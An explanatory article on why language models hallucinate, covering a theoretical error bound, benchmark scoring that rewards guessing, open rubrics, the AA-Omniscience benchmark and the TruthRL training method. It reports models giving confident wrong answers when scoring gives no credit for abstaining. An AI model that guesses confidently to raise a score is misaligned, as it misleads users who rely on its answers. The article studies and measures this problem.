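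The other mistake is to reject a valid text because its probability is low. Valid texts make up half the test, so low-probability texts are twice as common in the training distribution as these mistakes are in the test. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in training. Few of those it writes can be valid, and the rest must be errors, because V valid texts with a probability of at most 1/E each have a total probability of at most V/E.

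Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misjudges only the valid half of the test. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

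The bound is this tight only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a yes-or-no question, V/E is 1, and the bound is uninformative unless the model judges worse than chance.

Pretraining should keep the other correction, δ, small because, as Kalai and colleagues show, δ equals the slope of the training loss when one scales the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff up or down together. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same reason for the calibration of base models.

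A model can still avoid the errors implied by the bound if it is miscalibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output no longer resembles the training text, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. It can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense, where stated confidence matches the share of correct answers.

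Some errors come from a model's design rather than a lack of information. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from only the previous two. After "out of", such a model makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it", so it gets at least half of the choices between "her mind" and "his mind" wrong, however much text it learns from. Modern models have a milder version of this problem when they count letters, because they process tokens rather than individual letters.

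### Birthdays that appear once

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the judging error depends on how much the training text leaves out. A base model's error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least roughly the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text.

Facts that appear only once in the text, called singletons, determine the error rate because they are a guide to how many facts are missing altogether. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If someone reads 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the sample, the chance that the next statement concerns a new person is about 200/1,000, or 20%.

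The errors come from the missing facts. Training can't depend on an answer that never appeared, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. No model could predict them. The supplement also describes a calibrated program that memorises every birthday it has seen, including the singletons, and guesses the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the bound can hardly be improved.

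For N training examples and a singleton rate s, the full bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with a probability of at least 99%. The third term is large unless there is a lot of data. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while 100 million guarantee 18.0%. These guarantees are cautious, and the expected error rate is near 20% in both cases.

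The theorem assumes that every question has one right answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the other answers, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues point out that relaxing some of these assumptions would probably lead to more errors, since real training text contains falsehoods and states facts in many ways. But the assumption of randomness can make the bound too high. For instance, someone's name often hints at where they were born, so a model can guess a birthplace better than a birthday.

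A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors either. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' pages and authors' CVs, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may be the cause, since a simple database of titles would be more reliable than a neural network.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) tested an earlier form of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala had proved in 2024 for models that generate text without being given a question. They took 20,000 facts about films from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each fact was repeated, drew 5,000 training examples, and trained a "bigram" model, which chooses each item based on the one before it. The model generated 5,000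 lists, and they counted any list that didn't match a real film as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the model by counting some training examples one extra time. This reduced hallucinations, as one would expect from the δ term. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and Miao and Kearns propose putting some back. They also found the link between singletons and hallucinations in language models that learned facts from examples in the prompt.

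The bigram test supports the theory, but the test is crude. A bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so many of its false lists must come from its poor design rather than from rare facts. Miao and Kearns report that models that look further back hallucinated less, although the same relationships held.

Repeating facts also works better for free writing than for answering questions. A model that can choose which film to write about can avoid mistakes by picking one that its training text covers well. But a model asked about a person who never appeared in its training text can only guess or abstain.

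### No credit for "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to abstain on such questions, and to some extent it does. But in November 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave a confident wrong answer. Claude's answer, "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", doesn't match the letters.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Right-or-wrong grading sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds at any level of confidence, even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

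"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. These nine include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the mathematics tests Omni-MATH and MATH, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know". A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and "I don't know" probably counts as such a reply. A fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

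The survey is small, and abstention matters more for some of these tests than for others. A failed bug fix doesn't mislead anyone the way a false birthday does, especially if someone runs the code before using it. The leaderboards also leave out tests that accept "I don't know" as an answer. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, has such a test on its safety leaderboard, which includes questions about social stereotypes that the text doesn't give enough information to answer.

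Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this can't replace credit for abstaining. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Some users will ignore the low confidence and believe the answer.

Results from two OpenAI models illustrate how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues gave each model the full SimpleQA test without mentioning how they would score the answers. The last two columns are in points per 100 questions.

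| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer, L, exceeds about 0.08, so o4-mini is the better choice only if one right answer makes up for more than 12 wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, even GPT-5-mini would have scored higher by never answering.

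o4-mini doesn't even seem to know more. When the instructions said never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given freely. Its pattern confidence was a useful guide to which questions it should leave alone.

Wei Xing objected to the preprint in *The Conversation* in September 2025, arguing that frequent abstention may drive users away. The 63% abstention rate on SimpleQA probably exaggerates the problem, because the benchmark asks about obscure facts, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, and the models had to answer from memory. A product with web search would need to abstain less often. Still, if customers prefer confident answers, companies have a reason to supply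 them even under new scoring rules.

Developers can resist the pressure from benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much of today's guessing it causes. That would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing the results. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and developers like OpenAI choose which scores to optimise and advertise, so developers share the blame with the people who design the tests.

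### Open rubrics

A simple way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers. Separate hallucination tests could do this, as AA-Omniscience does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests have little effect when many others reward guessing, so they want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

There is no single right penalty, however, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Some developers already report a net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer and so rewards answering above 50% confidence. That threshold is too low for a lift's weight limit, though higher than a pub quiz needs. If the test doesn't state its penalty, the model also has to guess how cautious to be.

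Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring in the question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a mistake and abstain when the penalty is large, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

The rubric has two equivalent forms. The usual one gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. The other gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, where t is the correctness threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, abstaining scores 0.75, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3, which is the first form with a penalty of 3.

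Kalai and colleagues used the second version in their experiment because they consider it easier to understand. Their instruction also states the threshold, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used the first version in prompts for 11 leading models. In its harshest condition, a wrong answer loses 100 points, and the prompt includes an instruction to maximise expected reward. The model has to work out that it should answer only if its confidence is above 100/101, or about 99%.

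On the second scale, a model that always abstains gets 90% of the points when t is 0.9. A leaderboard that used only this threshold could rank that model above one that is right 85% of the time. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by testing a range of penalties, including zero, where always abstaining earns no points.

They concede that users rarely state a penalty. Tests with hidden scoring are more realistic in this respect, and could measure whether a model treats a question about a lift as more serious than one about an acronym without being told to. Someone would have to decide how serious each mistake is, though. An open rubric avoids that decision but doesn't test whether the model can judge seriousness by itself. It seems most relevant to products where a developer can write the threshold into the instructions, such as a tool for checking drug doses.

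Another limitation is that the scoring recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. "I would guess 1956, but I'm not sure" scores the same as a flat "1956", although it is less misleading, and more useful than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this too. A test could give hedged answers partial credit, but a model might then hedge every answer, so the test would need a way to tell whether the hedges were justified.

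### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would make a method that reduces hallucinations look worth adopting. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple consistency check. The check has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
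3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

This check is related to semantic entropy but uses two answers instead of ten. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Hidden scoring, L = 0 | Hidden scoring, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
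| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With hidden scoring and no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, the check lowered the scores of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. Claude's wrong answers fell from 30% to 20%, and its right answers from 37% to 34%.

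With an open rubric, the check raised every score at every penalty. At L = 0, where abstaining could not have helped, the researchers replaced the usual third step with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains there therefore come from choosing between two attempts. They show that a system that knows the penalty can use its second attempt in the way that scores best, but they don't show that abstention has become compatible with high accuracy.

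Much of the incentive comes from the penalty itself rather than from printing it. At L = 1, the check raised all four scores even when the scoring was hidden. Printing the rubric also helped, by changing how the models answered. Without the check, printing it raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Stating the scoring rule also made the accuracy figures fairer. Claude got 37% of the questions right under hidden scoring and 46% with a rubric that included instructions to guess. It went from 12 percentage points behind GPT-5 to 4, so most of the original gap reflected a difference in willingness to guess.

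The check takes extra computation because the model has to answer twice and then compare its answers. It would miss any falsehood that the model repeats both times, such as the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Kalai and colleagues chose the check for its simplicity and note that better methods exist. They ran all four models on default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so the table doesn't rank them fairly.

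At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At L = 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though its instructions were to abstain below that level.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues attribute these negative scores to overconfidence. But a model with accurate confidence estimates could get the same score if it answered even when its confidence was below the threshold, and that fault calls for a different remedy.

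Kalai and colleagues report that the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much less response to stated penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), with penalties from 0.1 to 100 stated in the prompts. The models answered almost everything even at the highest penalties, and adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

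The reason the results differ is unclear. The type of question may matter more than the wording of the rubric, since a small test by Kalai and colleagues suggested that penalties work about as well as rewards for abstaining. SimpleQA questions are about single facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't, whereas the other tests mostly involve reasoning. A model that has worked through a problem already has an answer and may be less likely to abstain.

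Wang and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence and had a program decide whether to answer, using the threshold L/(1 + L). On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude that models often have useful confidence estimates but fail to act on them.

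The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because abstaining on randomly chosen questions would also move a negative score towards zero. All ten models still scored below zero when the program decided whether to answer, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Stated confidence on this test was far too high for any threshold rule to work well. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

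Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the possible faults more carefully. To follow a rubric, a model must treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on each requirement, using 1,000 short factual questions and the rubric wording of Kalai and colleagues.

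At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by less than one point with it.

A model that abstains at a threshold of 0.5 should also abstain on the same question at 0.9, unless its belief about the answer has changed. Without the "I abstain" line, models broke this rule on up to 40% of questions. Someone who saw only the abstention rates would miss this, and could mistake a reaction to the phrase "I abstain" for sensitivity to the penalty. Moon recommends also reporting whether decisions respond to the threshold and which questions the model chooses to answer.

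To test the comparison by itself, Moon showed each model an answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer under the rubric. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. They didn't have to estimate the probability themselves, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for the failure in models of this size.

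The rising abstention rates of GPT-5 and the others suggest that larger models may do better. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded to a stated threshold, although it was too cautious when the threshold was low. Neither result shows whether a large model makes the comparison correctly when given the probability, which would be simple to test.

One way Moon also tried to enforce the threshold was to ask the model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, convert its reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and let a program decide whether to answer or abstain. This guarantees that the system never answers more questions as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.5, it clearly scored better than the "I abstain" line, as long as the conversion used the same questions as the test. When Moon fitted the conversion on one collection of trivia questions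 and applied it to another, the system scored worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.75.

The other was to train a model, OLMo 3 7B, to make the right decision at particular thresholds. When trained on two thresholds, it didn't respond consistently to others. When trained on four, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its individual decisions still often didn't follow the rule it had been trained on.

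## AA-Omniscience: a benchmark that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall that deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released it in November 2025.

### Questions and scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough, so low scores are partly a result of the design.

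Models answer without search or other tools, so everything they get right comes from parametric memory. They are told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Because they aren't told how much better, this is not an open rubric.

A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits not knowing counts as an abstention, even if it then suggests possible answers.

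With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, a abstentions, and N questions in total, the three published figures are

accuracy = c/N

net score = 100 × (c − i)/N

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and uses the points scheme with a penalty (L) of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, rather than among all questions, which makes it easy to misread. GPT-5, set to reason at length, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

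The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* misstates this definition. It describes the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which would be 100% for every model.

### Results on the first version

Of the 36 models tested at launch, only Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The table shows some of the launch results and a few later ones, all from the first version of the test. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the two columns before it, as are the net scores of Haiku, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Fable 5.

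| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 43 |

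Gemini 3 Pro, released within days of the benchmark, ranked first even though it had the highest hallucination rate in the table. It answered so many more questions correctly than its rivals that this outweighed the penalty for its wrong answers.

The best net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year, and most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers fell by only 7 points. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in the final table for the benchmark's first version, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

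Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model depended on the subject. Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

Small differences between models deserve some caution. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55%, well below the 63.6% rate that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Fable 5 also passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for safety reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when Fable 5 launched that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so part of the score comes from Opus 4.8's answers.

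### Version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology, it removed 600 questions that it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones.

Most models score lower on the new version, although the models have not changed. But Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46, so scores can't be converted simply between versions. GPT-6 Astra's 44 on the old version therefore can't be compared directly with a rival's 54 on the new one.

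The company also published a new sample of questions. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of 86 models differed by an average of only 0.2 points between this public sample and the private questions. The sample is evidently representative, but developers could still train on it later.

At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released two weeks earlier, had a hallucination rate of 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

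The order may have changed, because Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all came out later in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of that index, so Fable 5.2 could lead the index without having a higher net score than Carbon on AA-Omniscience.

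### Comparing Fable 5.1 and Carbon

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, but Carbon has the better net score. Which model gives more useful answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

The published figures are enough to work this out. Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that 22% of its answers were wrong, and its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. For Carbon, let r be the share of right answers. Its hallucination rate of 11% means that wrong answers make up 0.11 × (1 − r) of all questions, so

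r − 0.11 × (1 − r) = 0.54

r = 0.65/1.11 ≈ 0.586.

Carbon was therefore right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 4.6%. It left about 37% without a full answer, compared with 10% for Fable. The next table gives the points per 100 questions at different penalties.

| Error penalty (L) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0 | 58.6 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| 1 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
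| 3 | 2.0 | 44.8 |
| 9 | −130.0 | 17.2 |

The two models are level when

68 − 22L = 58.6 − 4.6L,

which gives L = 9.4/17.4, or about 0.54. Fable is the better choice below that penalty and Carbon above it. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60.

A penalty of 0.54 corresponds to a correctness threshold of 35%. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so about 35% of its extra answers were right. That might suit someone looking for leads to check, but it is unlikely to suit someone who will act on the answers directly.

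The comparison also assumes that an abstention is worth nothing. In a product with search, an abstention can trigger a search for the answer. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit such products. Suppose a system looks up every question that its model doesn't answer, and 80% of these searches produce the right answer. The system would get about 88 of 100 questions right with Carbon and about 76 with Fable. Even with no penalty for errors, it would get more questions right with Carbon as long as more than about 35% of the searches succeeded. These estimates treat partly correct answers as abstentions and assume that the questions are equally easy to look up for both models.

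### How each score can mislead

GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the launch questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer, and one that refuses every question has a rate of zero. A very low rate alone is therefore almost no evidence of a model's knowledge. In September 2026, the model with the lowest rate on the first version of the benchmark, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about one billion weights.

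The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 abstained or was partly correct on 10. If it answered one of those 10 correctly instead, its wrong answers would stay at 22, but the number of responses that were not fully correct would fall from 32 to 31. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 69% to 71%.

Net score avoids this problem, but it fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 for every use. It can also hide large differences in behaviour, because a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, the same as one that never answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

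The AA-Omniscience paper suggests that a later version of the benchmark could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. Always abstaining would still score 0, but a model that answered everything and was right half the time would score 25. With that penalty, Fable 5.1 would be 0.7 points ahead of Carbon instead of 8 behind, although rounding could reverse such a small lead. The choice of penalty can therefore affect which model ranks first.

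### Developers' responses

Kalai and colleagues doubt that a separate hallucination test can achieve much while the headline benchmarks reward guessing. This objection applies less to AA-Omniscience, because it counts towards a headline score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis added it in version 4.0 of the index and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, which gives no credit for abstaining.

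The current Index doesn't use the net score, however. It gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the share of non-correct responses that were not wrong (100% minus the hallucination rate). Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that counts only right answers.

Even a 5% share can affect which model ranks first. Tom's Hardware reported that Carbon led the Index with 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5. Under the current weights, Carbon gets about 10.3 points from AA-Omniscience. Opus 5.5 would get about 9.0 if its accuracy was 66%, as it was at a slightly lower effort setting. The gap would then be about 1.3 points, which is more than Carbon's lead.

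Using the hallucination rate also means the Index can slightly penalise a model for giving a right answer instead of abstaining. In the example in which Fable 5.1 answers one more question correctly, it would gain 0.10 Index points for accuracy but lose 0.11 for its higher hallucination rate. A net score would reward that answer in full.

PYMNTS notes that both Anthropic and Google cite the Index, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release. But Zvi Mowshowitz's list of the benchmark graphs in the GPT-6.2 launch, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, includes the Index and not AA-Omniscience. A reader of that launch would see a combined figure without learning how often the model guesses.

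Since the benchmark appeared, some models have started guessing less and others more. The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The new questions are unlikely to explain such a large fall, because Fable 5.1's rate changed only from about 73% to 69% between versions of the benchmark. Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points, to 50%. Fable 5.1 then gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, so its net score didn't change.

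Developers can therefore raise a net score in two ways, only one of which involves less guessing. Google's results show that a leading model can abstain often and still come first, but Google may have made its models more cautious for reasons other than the benchmark.

Caution on short questions may also carry over only partly to longer work. On AA-Omniscience, a model decides once per question whether to answer, under instructions that invite it to abstain. When it writes a memo, it has to make that decision for every claim, usually without being reminded. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at the benchmark's launch. But on HalluHard, a benchmark that uses longer conversations, Haiku hallucinated more than the larger Claude models, at 79.5% compared with 60% for Opus, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

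Google's own statements also support this. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Carbon reduced unsupported claims by twice as much as Argon did, but Argon is the more cautious of the two on AA-Omniscience.

Artificial Analysis now penalises fabrication in longer work too. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, models write legal documents from case files, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a pass rate more than twice that of Fable 5.2 on this test. The pass rate depends on both legal skill and accuracy, so a higher rate doesn't show that a model fabricates less. The lowest possible score is zero, so a model that can't complete the task scores no worse by making something up than by abstaining.

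## TruthRL: rewarding abstention during training

AA-Omniscience tests models after training and deducts points for wrong answers. A developer can also use such points during training, as a reward that changes the model's weights. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ternary reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. (These are not the Wei and colleagues who built SAFE.) The method first appeared in September 2025, the same month as the preprint by Kalai and colleagues.

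### Learning from a group of answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a judge scores them, and a training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely. TruthRL uses a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model answers each question several times, and the program compares the answers within that group. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

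advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a model tries a hard question four times, gets it wrong three times and abstains once. A right-or-wrong reward gives all four replies −1. Each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The ternary reward gives each wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The abstention's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58.

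On an easy question with three right answers and one abstention, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the abstention has an advantage of about −1.73. The table also includes a question of medium difficulty.

| Group of four replies | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Abstention, right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | – | −0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
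| 3 right, 1 abstention | +0.58 | – | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Under the ternary reward, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the abstention rule with a penalty (L) of 1. The same reward therefore teaches the model to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones. With a right-or-wrong reward, abstaining never has a positive advantage.

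### Results with and without retrieval

Wei and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of questions for testing retrieval systems. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents. They compared TruthRL with prompting alone and with several other training methods. One of these methods, R-Tuning, finds training questions that the model gets wrong in all 256 attempts, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the resulting set of answers.

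The table shows Llama's averages over the four sets. "Wrong" is the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly. The paper calls this the hallucination rate, but AA-Omniscience uses that name for a different measure.

| Setting | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Prompting | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| No retrieval | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 |
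| No retrieval | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| No retrieval | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |
| Retrieval | Prompting | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Retrieval | R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| Retrieval | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Retrieval | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

Without retrieval, TruthRL and R-Tuning abstained about equally often, but TruthRL answered 31.0% of questions correctly, compared with 19.9% for R-Tuning. TruthRL was therefore much better at choosing which questions to abstain on.

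The right-or-wrong reward produced the highest accuracy in both settings. With retrieval, TruthRL gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward did, so it is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.27. It isn't cautious enough for a penalty of 3, because only about 70% of its answers were right. At that penalty it would score −12, which is worse than never answering.

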